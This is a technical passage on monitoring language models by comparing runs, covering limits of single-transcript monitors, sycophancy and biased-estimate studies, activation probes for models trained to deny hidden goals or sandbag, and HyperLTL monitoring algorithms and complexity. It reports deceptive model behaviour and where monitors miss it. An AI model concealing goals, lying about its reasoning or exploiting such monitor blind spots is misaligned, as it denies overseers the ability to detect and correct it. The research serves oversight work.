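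The coin replaced an earlier method that had failed, in which Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand. Two leading language models had certified all 40 pairs as impossible to decide from one transcript. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the stranger's value was the larger or later one. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven about three times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking large values, without detecting leaks at all. The correction overturned three of Xu's earlier findings. This is a good reason to prove that a transcript lacks the answer, since a pair of values can look plausible to a judge and still be biased.

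Nine models took the corrected test, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At TV = 0 they all scored about 50%, the best possible result. At TV = 1 they averaged 60.9% and the best model scored 70%, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the right list scored 100%.

The program had the lists and the models did not. Xu accounts for such differences in knowledge by splitting a monitor's shortfall from 100% accuracy into three parts. No monitor can recover the irreducible part, ½ − ½TV. The knowledge part arises because the monitor lacks facts it needs to tell the transcripts apart. It equals ½(TV − TV_H), where TV_H is the largest difference in probability that any rule based on the monitor's own knowledge can find. The utilisation part is the remainder, which the monitor could have recovered with what it knew.

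A control test separates having knowledge from using it. In this test, the software singles out one address on the correct list, and only leaks contain that address. TV is again 1, but you can't tell from an address that the software singled it out. The last three columns of the table below are in rounded percentage points.

| Value shown in a leak | TV | Models' average | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
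|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random value of the right kind | 0 | About 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Singled-out value of the right kind | 1 | 49.8% | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Value of the wrong kind | 1 | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39 |

The 39-point gap in the last row is surprising, because these models presumably know that a blood group is not an address. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the stated value was of the right kind, the average of the seven models tested with and without it rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At TV = 0 the same instruction made little difference (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as the limit requires. Most of the loss came from models not checking for the right kind of value, and Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points. The more capable models did not have visibly smaller gaps, but with nine models only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

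### Information and procedure

When TV = 0, the monitor needs something from outside the transcript. Xu independently varied what information the monitor had and whether it had a rule to block if the stated values differed. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over nine models in the first two rows and six in the third.

| Information | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor imagines a second run) |
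| A second run, with other customers' data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value, from storage | 68.2% | 100% |

Neither information nor a rule was enough alone. One model scored 49% without the rule even though it was given the customer's true value. In the biased first version, models given the true value had averaged 90%, partly because they could judge by the size of the number. With a real second run and the rule, all nine models scored at least 20 points higher than with an imagined run, though individual scores still ranged from 70% to 100%. These figures count false alarms as well as misses, so they are better evidence that comparison helps than the nine-judge study is.

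The third row implies that an operator who has the right answer on file does not need a second run to check a claim such as 18 − 12 = 5. Comparing runs is worthwhile when no such record exists, as with the verdict on an essay or the choice of a meeting slot.

Giving a monitor more text from the same run does not help. Xu rebuilt the test with sessions of 2 to 64 turns, and the scores of monitors given one transcript stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%. The pattern also held for transcripts produced by exploiting a real flaw in server software that delivered one customer's stored data to another. Monitors scored about 50% when given one of these transcripts and over 90% when given two transcripts and the rule.

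### Runs that a model only imagines

Having the monitor predict a second run saves the cost of a real one, but the prediction adds no information because the monitor computes it from the transcript it already has. The limit of ½ + ½TV applies to everything that a monitor can compute from one transcript, including predicted runs.

The models in Xu's test also imagined the correct value only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess from the list of four. In 62% of cases they repeated the value in the transcript, and then they nearly always approved. When they imagined a different value, the rule required them to block, but they did so only 15% of the time. Xu also offered the option "cannot verify", the only correct answer, and the models chose it in 12.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of clean runs.

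Models have similar trouble working out how they would answer without a piece of information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured each answer as the log odds of "yes" against "no". Mentioning race and gender moved the answer by 3.85 on average. When they asked the model to answer as it would have without knowing these facts, the difference from the answer it gave when they were left out grew to 9.24. The difference fell below 3.85 only when the model received the answer of a copy that had not seen the person's race or gender.

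Stronger models may be better at imagining counterfactuals. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often succeeded when asked to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Imagining counterfactuals more accurately could reduce the knowledge and utilisation parts of the shortfall, but not the irreducible part.

### Signs that real violations leave

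The most serious objection to Xu's 50% is that the benchmark itself sets the total variation distance (TV) to 0. Real violations may leave signs in a single transcript, which would make it more informative.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, provide a test on behaviour that nobody planted. They collected odd responses by several models to real users' prompts, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Claude Opus 4.8 then read one transcript and a description of one edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It ranked a random edit that mattered above a random edit that did not about 81% of the time. (This measure is called AUROC, and chance is 50%.)

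One of their tests concerns sycophancy. A user describes a quarrel that someone posted online and adds "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole", and the model agrees. Every case in the test contains such an agreement, so Opus has to judge whether the model would have given the same verdict without the user's opinion. When the model under study was the small Qwen3-8B, Opus caught 67% of the cases in which the opinion had changed the verdict and wrongly flagged 12% of the others, a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. For the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, it caught 32% and wrongly flagged 3%, a balanced accuracy of 64.5%. Rearranging Xu's inequality shows that TV in these two sets of transcripts must be at least 0.55 and 0.29, respectively.

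Opus's performance was limited partly by a lack of information about the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the measured effects of thousands of other edits to its prompts. The trained model detected 82% of the sycophantic cases with a 9% false-positive rate, although its training had not included sycophancy tests of this kind. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5%, so TV must be at least 0.73 for Qwen3-8B.

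Real sycophancy can be quite visible in a single transcript. But detection was easier in this test than it would be in deployment, because Karvonen and colleagues left out cases in which the opinion had a moderate effect, half of the cases were violations, and the predictor knew which sentence to suspect. Even then, Opus missed two thirds of the violations by the larger model.

Models also differ in what they write in their reasoning. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the side that favored the charity about 90% of the time, whichever side that was, compared with the 50% expected of an unbiased model. The written reasoning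 of Qwen and Gemini models often stated that they were aiming for the donation, so a monitor could have caught these cases from one transcript. The reasoning of Claude models often stated that the estimate was honest and ignored the bet.

A reader might still suspect bias from a single transcript. In one run with the threshold at 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised its estimate downwards until it reached 36 million and stopped. But each revision looks defensible, and people who check their sums also revise them. Betley and colleagues could therefore estimate what share of a model's answers the bet had biased, but could not determine whether it had biased any particular answer.

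GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were old models by December 2026. The 60.9% at TV = 1 is specific to those models and their prompts, and we should expect current models to do better, but they cannot improve on the 50% at TV = 0. The judges in the nine-judge study were more recent, and they detected no more when they saw one step at a time.

### Reading activations

An operator with access to a model's internals can record activations as well as text. Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it reads and writes, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to find patterns in them. Adding activations to a trace cannot lower TV, because the monitor can always ignore them.

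The rise can be large. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Other researchers had trained one of them to pursue that goal, so only that model's denial was a lie. After the written reasoning was removed, the two models' transcripts had the same structure. The paper's probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. Results were less even across eight models with different hidden goals. They were above 90% for five of the models but 63% for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics.

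A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure to deceive, a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for an operator who screens millions of turns.

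Lies are easier for a probe to detect than an output's dependence on some input. A model that lies may represent the truth internally while it writes something else, whereas a model that favours a user's opinion need not represent that it would have told another user the opposite. Karvonen and colleagues gave their predictor three tools for interpreting activations, but none improved its forecasts of how an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them.

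Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally for customers on the free tier. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms. When a free user asked the same question, the model gave the same denial, and the probe flagged 2% of these denials at the same false-alarm rate. The model does not steer free users, and its activations in their runs give little hint of how it treats business customers, so someone has to run it again as a business customer to find out.

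## How monitors check a formula over many runs

A program can check several runs of a language model against a HyperLTL formula. How the program works depends on how the runs arrive, and *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three input models. In the parallel model, a fixed number of runs proceed side by side, as when an operator sends one request from two accounts. In the unbounded sequential model, runs arrive one after another with no known limit on their number, as in the log of a deployed assistant. The bounded sequential model differs only in that the maximum number of runs is known in advance, for example because an auditor plans to run at most 500 test conversations.

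### What a monitor has to remember

A monitor that checks each run separately can discard the run when it ends. If the rule is that an agent must never delete a file it does not own, Monday's run does not affect whether Tuesday's run complies. But a monitor for "same request, same verdict" must keep a verdict for every request it has processed. If the assistant tells Ana that her essay is good enough to hand in and later tells Ben that the same essay is not, the monitor can detect the conflict only if it kept the first verdict. A simple monitor keeps every run and compares each new one with all the others, so its memory and its work per run keep growing.

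| Input model | What the monitor stores | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | The state of each comparison in progress | Whether these runs satisfy the formula |
| Unbounded sequential | Earlier runs, or what they require of later ones | Violations of formulas that use only "for all" |
| Bounded sequential | The same, up to the bound | Whether these runs satisfy the formula, once the last has arrived |

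In the unbounded model, a monitor can never confirm a "for all" formula (unless the formula is trivially true), because the next run may violate it. It can neither confirm nor refute most formulas that also contain "there is a run", because the next run may match an earlier run that had no match, or may have no match itself. Limiting the number of runs lets the monitor reach a verdict, but that verdict covers only the runs collected.

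The parallel model is the easiest to monitor. When the runs are already complete, the monitor can read them backwards, which is faster because the truth of "b happens at some later step" depends on later steps, and the monitor has already evaluated those.

### A monitor for "same request, same verdict"

Let us build a monitor for the toy assistant, which answers two questions about one borderline essay. Let h be true at a turn if the user asks whether the essay is good enough to hand in, and false if the user asks whether it is under 1,000 words. Let y be true if the assistant answers yes. The requirement is:

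`∀π. ∀π′. (y_π ↔ y_π′) W ¬(h_π ↔ h_π′)`

The operator **W** ("weak until") requires its left side to hold at every step until its right side becomes true, which may never happen. The formula therefore requires two conversations to receive the same answers for as long as their users ask the same questions. After the questions diverge, it requires nothing more of that pair.

Software can translate the part after the quantifiers into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads. Ours has three states:

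- **Comparing.** This is the starting state. If the two questions at the current turn differ, move to *released*. If the questions match and the answers differ, move to *alarm*. Otherwise stay.
- **Released.** The pair satisfies the formula whatever happens next.
- **Alarm.** The pair violates the formula, and no later turn can undo this.

The automaton has one slot for π and one for π′. The monitor builds it once and starts a copy for every pair of runs. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2019), in *RVHyper*, present a tool that works in this way. Suppose it receives three conversations in this order:

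| User | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Under 1,000 words? Yes (h false, y true) | Good enough? Yes (h true, y true) |
| Cleo | Good enough? Yes (h true, y true) | Under 1,000 words? Yes (h false, y true) |
| Ben | Under 1,000 words? Yes (h false, y true) | Good enough? No (h true, y false) |

The monitor stores Ana's conversation because there is no earlier one to compare it with. Cleo's first question differs from Ana's, so the monitor releases that pair at the first turn. When Ben's conversation begins, the monitor starts two copies of the automaton. The copy for Cleo and Ben moves to *released* immediately. The copy for Ana and Ben stays in *comparing* after the first turn because the questions and answers both match. At the second turn the questions match again but the answers differ, so the copy moves to *alarm*. The monitor returns Ana's and Ben's conversations as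 the witness.

### Skipping comparisons and sharing storage

Three runs can fill the two slots in nine ways, but we checked only three because a run cannot conflict with itself under this formula, and comparing Ana with Ben gives the same result as comparing Ben with Ana. RVHyper tests a formula for these two properties, reflexivity and symmetry, before monitoring begins.

It also tests for transitivity, which saves much more. If the formula required the same answers from all runs, whatever the question, the monitor could store the first run and compare every later run with only that one. Our formula is not transitive, because Ana's conversation is compatible with Cleo's, and Cleo's with Ben's, but Ana's conflicts with Ben's.

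The monitor can also discard redundant runs. One run dominates another if every future run compatible with the first is also compatible with the second. If Dora asks the same questions as Ana in the same order and gets the same answers, any later run that conflicts with Dora's also conflicts with Ana's, so the monitor can drop Dora's. Runs need not be identical for one to dominate the other. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a conference system in which every committee member must see each submitted paper one step later. A run in which an author submits papers at the second and third steps dominates a run in which the author submits only at the second.

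For a language model, how many runs the monitor can discard depends on the labels. If every request gets its own label, no two runs match, so the monitor can discard almost none and will find no violations. If there are only twenty types of request, most runs will repeat an earlier one, and the monitor can discard them.

Different runs may begin the same way. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees*, store all runs in one tree, where a shared beginning is a single path that branches at the first difference. Ana's and Ben's conversations would share the first turn and split at the second. The monitor needs a copy of its automaton for each pair of branches rather than each pair of runs. The table gives some of the gains, all on random runs of simulated systems and small circuits. The versions without the tree already avoided comparing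 a run with itself or checking the same pair in both orders.

| Test | Runs | Automaton copies, without and with the tree | Time, without and with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference, 8-bit input | 2,000 | 1,999,000 and 2 | 14.8 s and 0.2 s |
| Noninterference, 64-bit input | 2,000 | 1,999,000 and 248 | 32.6 s and 7.6 s |
| Circuit that switches between two inputs | 1,000 | 499,500 and 32 | 14.9 s and 0.5 s |
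| Counter circuit | 1,636 | 1,659,446 and 2 | 28.7 s and 0.4 s |

The saving shrinks as the input widens, because runs with more possible inputs diverge sooner. In a test on a protocol that gives two processes turns at a shared resource, the runs differed so much that checking for redundant runs took more time than it saved.

### Storing requirements instead of runs

A monitor can also store only what the old runs require of new ones. Hahn, Stenger and Tentrup (2019), in *Constraint-Based Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, do this by rewriting the formula each time an event arrives. They substitute the values from the current run for one of the two trace variables, which leaves an ordinary condition on any future run. After Ana's conversation, our formula becomes:

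`h₁ ∨ (y₁ ∧ (¬h₂ ∨ y₂))`

Here h₁ and y₁ describe the first turn of the new run, and h₂ and y₂ the second. If the new user opens with the same question as Ana, the first answer must be yes. If the second question also matches Ana's, the second answer must be yes too. Ben's run has h₁ false, y₁ true, h₂ true and y₂ false, which makes the condition false, so the monitor raises an alarm. In general, a standard solver for true-or-false constraints checks whether the new run can meet all the conditions collected so far.

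This method can combine overlapping requirements. Suppose one run requires that no later run do b at step 1 or 2, and another requires that no later run do b at step 1 or 3. Neither run dominates the other, so RVHyper's redundancy check keeps both, whereas this method reduces the two constraints to "no b at steps 1 to 3".

On 1,353 runs of a counter circuit, the faster of two constraint-based versions took 0.4 seconds and RVHyper took 19 seconds. RVHyper did not yet have prefix trees, which later cut its time on a similar test to 0.3 seconds. The constraint-based monitor also handles more propositions. For one family of formulas, RVHyper could not build its automaton for more than ten propositions, while Hahn and colleagues ran their monitor with up to 100. Ten is few for text, since ten true-or-false propositions can distinguish at most 1,024 types of request.

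The drawback of the constraint-based monitor, as Finkbeiner and colleagues point out, is that it reports a violation without identifying the runs that caused it. An auditor of a language model will usually want to read the two conversations involved, partly to check that the labels were right.

### Formulas that say "there is a run"

The formula for covert links between agents requires that, for any two runs with the same permitted messages, there is a third run that combines the plan from one with the action from the other. This third run may never appear in the log. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) lets the monitor construct it instead. The specification's author supplies a generator, a function that takes observed runs and returns constructed ones. The formula then begins `∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″ ∈ g(π, π′)`, where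 g is the generator, and the monitor can reach a verdict on each pair as soon as it has seen both runs.

Whether we can trust the verdict depends on the generator g. We can conclude that a partner exists only if the system could produce every run g returns. To conclude that no partner exists, we need g to cover every run the system could produce, at least in the respects the formula compares.

Chalupa and colleagues tested this on generalised noninterference with 30 small C and C++ programs and 200 observed runs of each. Their generator used symbolic execution, which explores a program's possible paths by treating its inputs as unknowns. For at least seven programs, the monitor with the generator found that the requirement held, while a monitor that looked for partners only among the observed runs reported a violation because those runs did not include the partners.

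Symbolic execution follows the branches in a program's source code, but a language model's possible outputs are not laid out in such branches. The obvious generator for a language model is replay, which returns only runs the model actually produced. Replay can therefore supply a missing partner run, but it cannot show that none exists.

Replay is much more useful for formulas with only "for all", where it can find the second run of a violating pair. Chalupa and colleagues simulated a robot that moves across a grid to a secret target cell. An observer sees which areas the robot crosses, and these should depend only on its public instructions. With a generator that reran the robot on the same instructions, the monitor typically detected a leak after one or two observed runs. Two random runs rarely share the same long instructions, so without the generator the monitor could need hundreds of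 runs, and when the instructions listed ten areas it never found the leak within its limit of 2,048. Finkbeiner and colleagues had the same problem when they tested circuits with random runs. They needed an average of 18 runs to find a violating pair in one circuit and 1,636 in another. Requests to a chatbot vary far more than the inputs of a circuit, so an operator who only waits for matching conversations may wait a very long time.

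### Turning text into propositions

All these algorithms take true-or-false propositions as input, but a language model produces text, so some component has to read "It's a solid piece, I'd submit it" and set y to true. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) calls this component a labelling function, or labeller. It can be a keyword search, a unit test, a trained classifier, a person or another language model. It may need the whole conversation so far, because one message is often not enough to determine whether a proposition is true. For example, the labeller needs the user's question to interpret the reply "Yes, definitely".

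Alamdari and colleagues monitor single runs by having a language model label the events at each step. A program then rewrites an LTL formula, much as Hahn and colleagues do, keeping only what the rest of the run must still satisfy. For example, if every invoice must eventually be paid, the arrival of an invoice adds the obligation "eventually pay", which remains until a payment occurs.

They compared this method with language models acting as judges, which read the whole log and the rules in plain English. The logs came from agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked meals in a text game or carried out simulated science experiments. A typical rule required one package to arrive before another. The score was F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Small models that only labelled events for the program matched or beat the largest models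 acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Alamdari and colleagues gave the judges the correct labels for every step, but the judges did not reliably improve, so their main difficulty was keeping track of the order of events. In another test, models read artificial logs and had to decide only whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart. Frontier models handled this rule well, but their accuracy fell in the same way when the rule was more complex.

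The study's design somewhat favours the program. Alamdari and colleagues determined the right answers by running their own monitor with perfect labels, so it could lose points only through labelling errors, whereas a judge could also lose them by interpreting an English rule differently. Labelling events in a text game is also easier than labelling whether an assistant has endorsed an essay. The study covers only rules about single runs, not comparisons between runs.

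Still, there is good reason to expect the same division of labour to help with pairs. The language models in Xu's experiment made mistakes even when they had both transcripts and a rule for comparing them. Once a labeller has extracted the two values, a program can compare them without error, so any remaining mistakes come from the labels.

### Lining up runs of different length

HyperLTL compares runs step by step, so when the runs are text, a whole turn or tool call makes more sense as a step than a single word does.

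Even then, an agent may search once before booking a flight in one run and three times in another. Chalupa and colleagues use a logic that can ignore this repetition and treat "search, search, search, book" and "search, book" as the same sequence. Ignoring repetition is a choice of projection like any other. If the number of searches is a signal that depends on private data, a monitor that ignores repetition will miss it.

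Removing repetition does not help when events come in a different order. The assistant told Cleo that the essay was good enough and told Ben that it was not, but our monitor released that pair because Cleo asked this question first and Ben asked it second. We could fix this by cutting each conversation into traces of one question and one answer. The monitor would then catch the conflict, but it would also ignore anything said before the question. If Ben had first pasted in a very negative review of the essay, a different answer might be reasonable, so the permitted view would have to include the relevant parts of the earlier conversation.

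When the shorter of two runs ends, RVHyper checks whether the automaton is in an acceptable state and then drops the pair. If one conversation has two turns and the other has ten, RVHyper doesn't check the last eight turns against the shorter conversation.

### One wrong label, many false alarms

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct only if the labeller makes no mistakes. Mistakes do more damage when a monitor compares runs. Suppose an assistant answers "yes" to 100 users about the same essay, and the labeller misreads one answer as "no". A monitor that checks single runs for "no" raises one false alarm. A monitor that compares pairs raises 99, because the mislabelled run conflicts with each of the others.

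If the labeller has an independent 1% chance of misreading each run, the chance of at least one error in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 runs, an error is nearly certain. A monitor that stops at the first violation will then almost always report one, even if the assistant is perfectly consistent. An error can also hide a real violation. If the labeller reads Ben's "no" as a "yes", the conflict disappears from every pair that contains his conversation.

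Discarding redundant runs can make an error harder to trace. If the monitor keeps only one run for each request and that run has the wrong label, every later run with the right label conflicts with it. If the monitor returns witnesses, a person or a second labeller can reread the two transcripts before anyone acts on the alarm. It makes sense to start with any run that appears in dozens of alarms.

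Errors that do not depend on the user matter less. If the labeller always labels "a solid piece" as a yes, it makes the same mistake in both runs and the comparison is still correct. Errors that vary with the input under test are dangerous. A language model that reads "I think it's brilliant" before it labels an ambiguous verdict may be more likely to label it a yes, and the resulting false alarms would look exactly like sycophancy in the assistant. It is therefore safer to show the labeller the question and the answer but not the user's opinion.

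## What the complexity results imply

Once a labeller has turned transcripts into propositions, we can ask how much time and memory a program needs to check them against a formula. The published answers range from trivial to impossible because they concern three different problems. Log checking means determining whether a finite collection of recorded runs satisfies the formula. Model checking means determining, from a complete description of a finite-state system, whether the set of all its possible runs satisfies the formula. Satisfiability checking means determining, from the formula alone, whether any set of runs could satisfy it.

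Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the time or memory that a program needs as its input grows. These are the classes we need, from easy to hard:

| Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|
| L | Working memory grows with the logarithm of the input's size |
| NL | The same, for a program that may also guess |
| P | Running time grows polynomially |
| NP, coNP | A program can check a proof of "yes" (NP) or of "no" (coNP) in polynomial time |
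| Σₖᵖ, Πₖᵖ (the polynomial hierarchy) | Like NP and coNP, but with k alternating rounds of "there is" and "for all" |
| PSPACE | Working memory grows polynomially |
| EXPSPACE, k-EXPSPACE | Working memory grows exponentially, or as a stack of k exponentials |
| Undecidable | No program gives the right answer for every input |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

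### Logs, graphs and whole systems

In *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*, Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2018) classify log checking and model checking by the shape of the structure that holds the runs. A tree stores shared beginnings once, an acyclic graph also stores shared endings once, and a general system may contain loops. The table shows how complexity grows with the size of this structure for a fixed formula, since only the log grows every day.

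| Formula | Tree | Acyclic graph | General finite-state system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "for all", or only "there is" | L | NL | NL |
| One alternation | L | coNP if it starts with "for all", NP if with "there is" | PSPACE |
| k alternations | L | Πₖᵖ or Σₖᵖ | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE |
| Any number of alternations | L | PSPACE | No fixed stack of exponentials is enough |

Checking a formula on a tree takes little memory because a program can go through the runs with nested loops. It needs one counter per trace variable for the current run, and a few more for positions within the runs. With a million runs, each trace variable's counter takes 20 bits, so the three trace variables in our formula for covert links between agents need 60 bits on top of the log itself. Alternating quantifiers takes no extra memory, because a "for all" loop stops at the first failure and a "there is" loop stops at the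 first success.

Acyclic graphs are harder to check than trees because a small graph can contain a huge number of runs. Suppose a workflow has ten steps, each of which goes one of two ways before the paths rejoin. A graph with 31 nodes describes all 1,024 possible runs, while a tree needs a separate branch for each. One trace variable stands for ten independent choices, so checking "for every run there is a run" resembles asking whether, for every setting of ten switches, some setting of ten others makes a given statement true.

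The harder complexity classes for graphs should not worry an operator with a recorded log. Compressing a million recorded runs into a graph does not change their number, and the operator can store them as a tree instead. The harder classes matter when the graph describes all the routes through a planned workflow, most of which nobody has recorded.

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner illustrate the difference with a leak that Bonakdarpour found in a website for managing academic conferences. Two papers were both marked as pending, but the session column said "not yet assigned" for one and was blank for the other. Only accepted papers needed a session, so comparing the two rows revealed both decisions. If the site is deterministic, a formula with two "for all" quantifiers forbids this leak. If it is nondeterministic, the formula needs a quantifier alternation, as in generalised noninterference. A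 third version, which allows leaks that the conference chair could have avoided while making the same decisions, has three alternations. Checking any of the three formulas on a tree is in L. On an acyclic graph, the complexity class rises from NL for the first to coNP for the second and Π₃ᵖ for the third.

### Why model checking is out of reach

HyperLTL's reputation for being hard to check comes from the column for general systems, but nobody can attempt the task in that column on a language model. A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a finite-state description would have to distinguish most of them. Even the formulas that need the least computation are then infeasible to check, because a model checker for a two-run formula explores pairs of states. Removing the alternations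 from a formula would not help, because the obstacle is the size of the system.

The software around the model, such as a fixed workflow with rules about which tools the agent may call, can be small enough to check. We can do this by assuming that the model may produce any output. If a formula whose only quantifiers are "for all runs" holds under that assumption, it also holds for the real agent, whose runs are a subset of the ones we checked. The same argument fails for formulas with "there is a run", because the run we found might be one that the real model never produces.

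HyperLTL cannot express some requirements on such software. If agents call subagents, which call further subagents, a specification may have to match every call with its return at any depth. *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* (2026) shows that model checking is undecidable for specifications that use an unrestricted stack, unless every quantifier in the formula is "there is". For many formulas, it becomes decidable if the events show where calls and returns occur.

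Specifying collusion may also require a stronger logic. Two agents have common knowledge of a plan if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. HyperLTL cannot express this. A logic that also quantifies over sets of runs can, but its model checking problem is undecidable in general. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026), in *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures*, proved that the problem is in PSPACE when the runs form a tree, and in P for a restricted version of the logic that can still express common knowledge.

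A check of common knowledge that takes little compute can still give a wrong answer. In these logics, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every run that looks the same to that agent. A log omits most such runs, so the agents will seem to know more than they do.

### Counting the pairs

A log-checking program that needs little memory may still take a long time if it compares every pair of transcripts. A million transcripts form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. If they come from 10,000 requests with 100 runs each, only 49.5 million pairs (4,950 per request) share a request. The program can skip the other pairs without missing a violation, because the formula "same request, same verdict" is automatically true of two runs with different requests.

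The covert-link formula involves three runs, so the difference is larger. For this formula, we would group the runs by what passed through the permitted channel. The times below assume that a program checks every pair or triple, at a million per second.

| Comparisons | One group of a million runs | 10,000 groups of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5 × 10¹¹ (6 days) | 49.5 million (50 seconds) |
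| Triples, in every order and with repeats | 10¹⁸ (32,000 years) | 10¹⁰ (3 hours) |

All verdicts within a group must be equal, so the program only has to compare each one with the first, which takes 990,000 comparisons across all groups. It can also count the verdicts to find the number of conflicting pairs. If an assistant answered yes 90 times and no 10 times to the same request, 90 × 10 = 900 of the 4,950 pairs conflict.

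A formula can be easy to check even when there are a huge number of tuples to consider. For example, the formula that limits a leak to ten bits is violated by any 1,025 runs that have the same open input and all produce different outputs. There are about 10⁶⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,025 runs from 2,000 with the same open input, but a program only has to check whether those 2,000 runs produce more than 1,024 distinct outputs. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner proved that checking "for all" formulas on a tree is coNP-complete when the number of quantifiers can grow with the input. That is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that the leak limit is hard to check.

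Grouping also reduces the number of calls to a language model. Suppose each call costs a tenth of a cent. Labelling each of a million transcripts once costs $1,000, after which ordinary software can compare the labels. Asking a model to judge all 49.5 million pairs would cost $49,500.

These savings depend on having groups of runs. If an operator has to create the 100 runs by replay, running the model may take more compute than checking the log.

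### What a finite log can settle

More computing power cannot make up for evidence missing from the log. A log is enough to decide whether a formula holds if no further runs could change the answer.

| Formula | Example | Can a log refute it? | Can a log confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "for all" | The same essay always gets the same verdict | Yes | No |
| Only "there is" | The assistant sometimes criticises an essay | No | Yes |
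| "For all, there is" | Whatever the agent writes after reading a secret file, it could also have written without reading it | Usually not | Usually not |

Even after a million consistent verdicts, the next two runs could be Ana's yes and Ben's no. A clean log can make such a conflict look unlikely, but estimating its probability requires assumptions about how the runs were sampled.

With "for all, there is", the answer can keep changing forever as the log grows. Suppose that on Monday an agent reads the secret file and writes "Postpone the launch". The log violates the requirement in the table because it contains no run in which the agent wrote this without reading the file. On Tuesday the agent writes the same thing without reading the file, so the log now satisfies the requirement. On Wednesday the agent reads the file and writes something new, and the log violates the requirement again.

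The problem disappears if "there is" ranges over a set that a program can list completely. Chalupa and colleagues give the example of a data structure that several processes use at once. Every recorded run must be equivalent to one in which the operations happen one at a time, in some order. Five agents that each write once can do so in only 120 orders, so a monitor can try them all and report a violation if none fits. The same applies to relative security if the reference agent is simple enough for us to list everything it could reveal.

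A formula is monitorable if every finite log can be extended to one that shows whether the formula holds. Even some formulas with only "for all" quantifiers are not monitorable. For example, `∀π. ∀π′. G F (y_π ↔ y_π′)` requires the answers in any two endless runs to agree infinitely often. However long they have disagreed, they could start to agree at the next step, so no finite log refutes the formula. For conversations that end, a rule such as "the answers must agree by the last turn" avoids the problem.

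*Monitoring Hyperproperties* shows that a program can test whether a formula is monitorable before anyone builds a monitor. The problem is PSPACE-complete for formulas without quantifier alternation when the number of runs is unbounded, and for all formulas when it is bounded. Testing an LTL formula for monitorability is in the same complexity class. The test is usually practical because its input is the formula rather than the log.

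### Checking the requirements themselves

Satisfiability matters when someone has written several requirements and wants to know whether any system could meet them all, or whether some are redundant. We wrote separate formulas for dependence on the user, the stated opinion and the wording, and mentioned a stronger formula that forbids all three. To check that the stronger formula implies the one about opinions, a program can search for a set of runs that satisfies the stronger formula but violates the one about opinions. If none exists, the implication holds.

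Whether a program can always find the answer depends on the order of the quantifiers. According to Finkbeiner, the problem is in PSPACE for formulas without alternation, in EXPSPACE for those in which every "there is" comes before every "for all", and undecidable for those in which "for all" is followed by "there is". Our implication falls under EXPSPACE, because a counterexample consists of two runs that violate the opinion formula in a set whose pairs all satisfy the stronger one. EAHyper, a tool for such formulas, can decide it. RVHyper uses EAHyper to find which comparisons it can skip.

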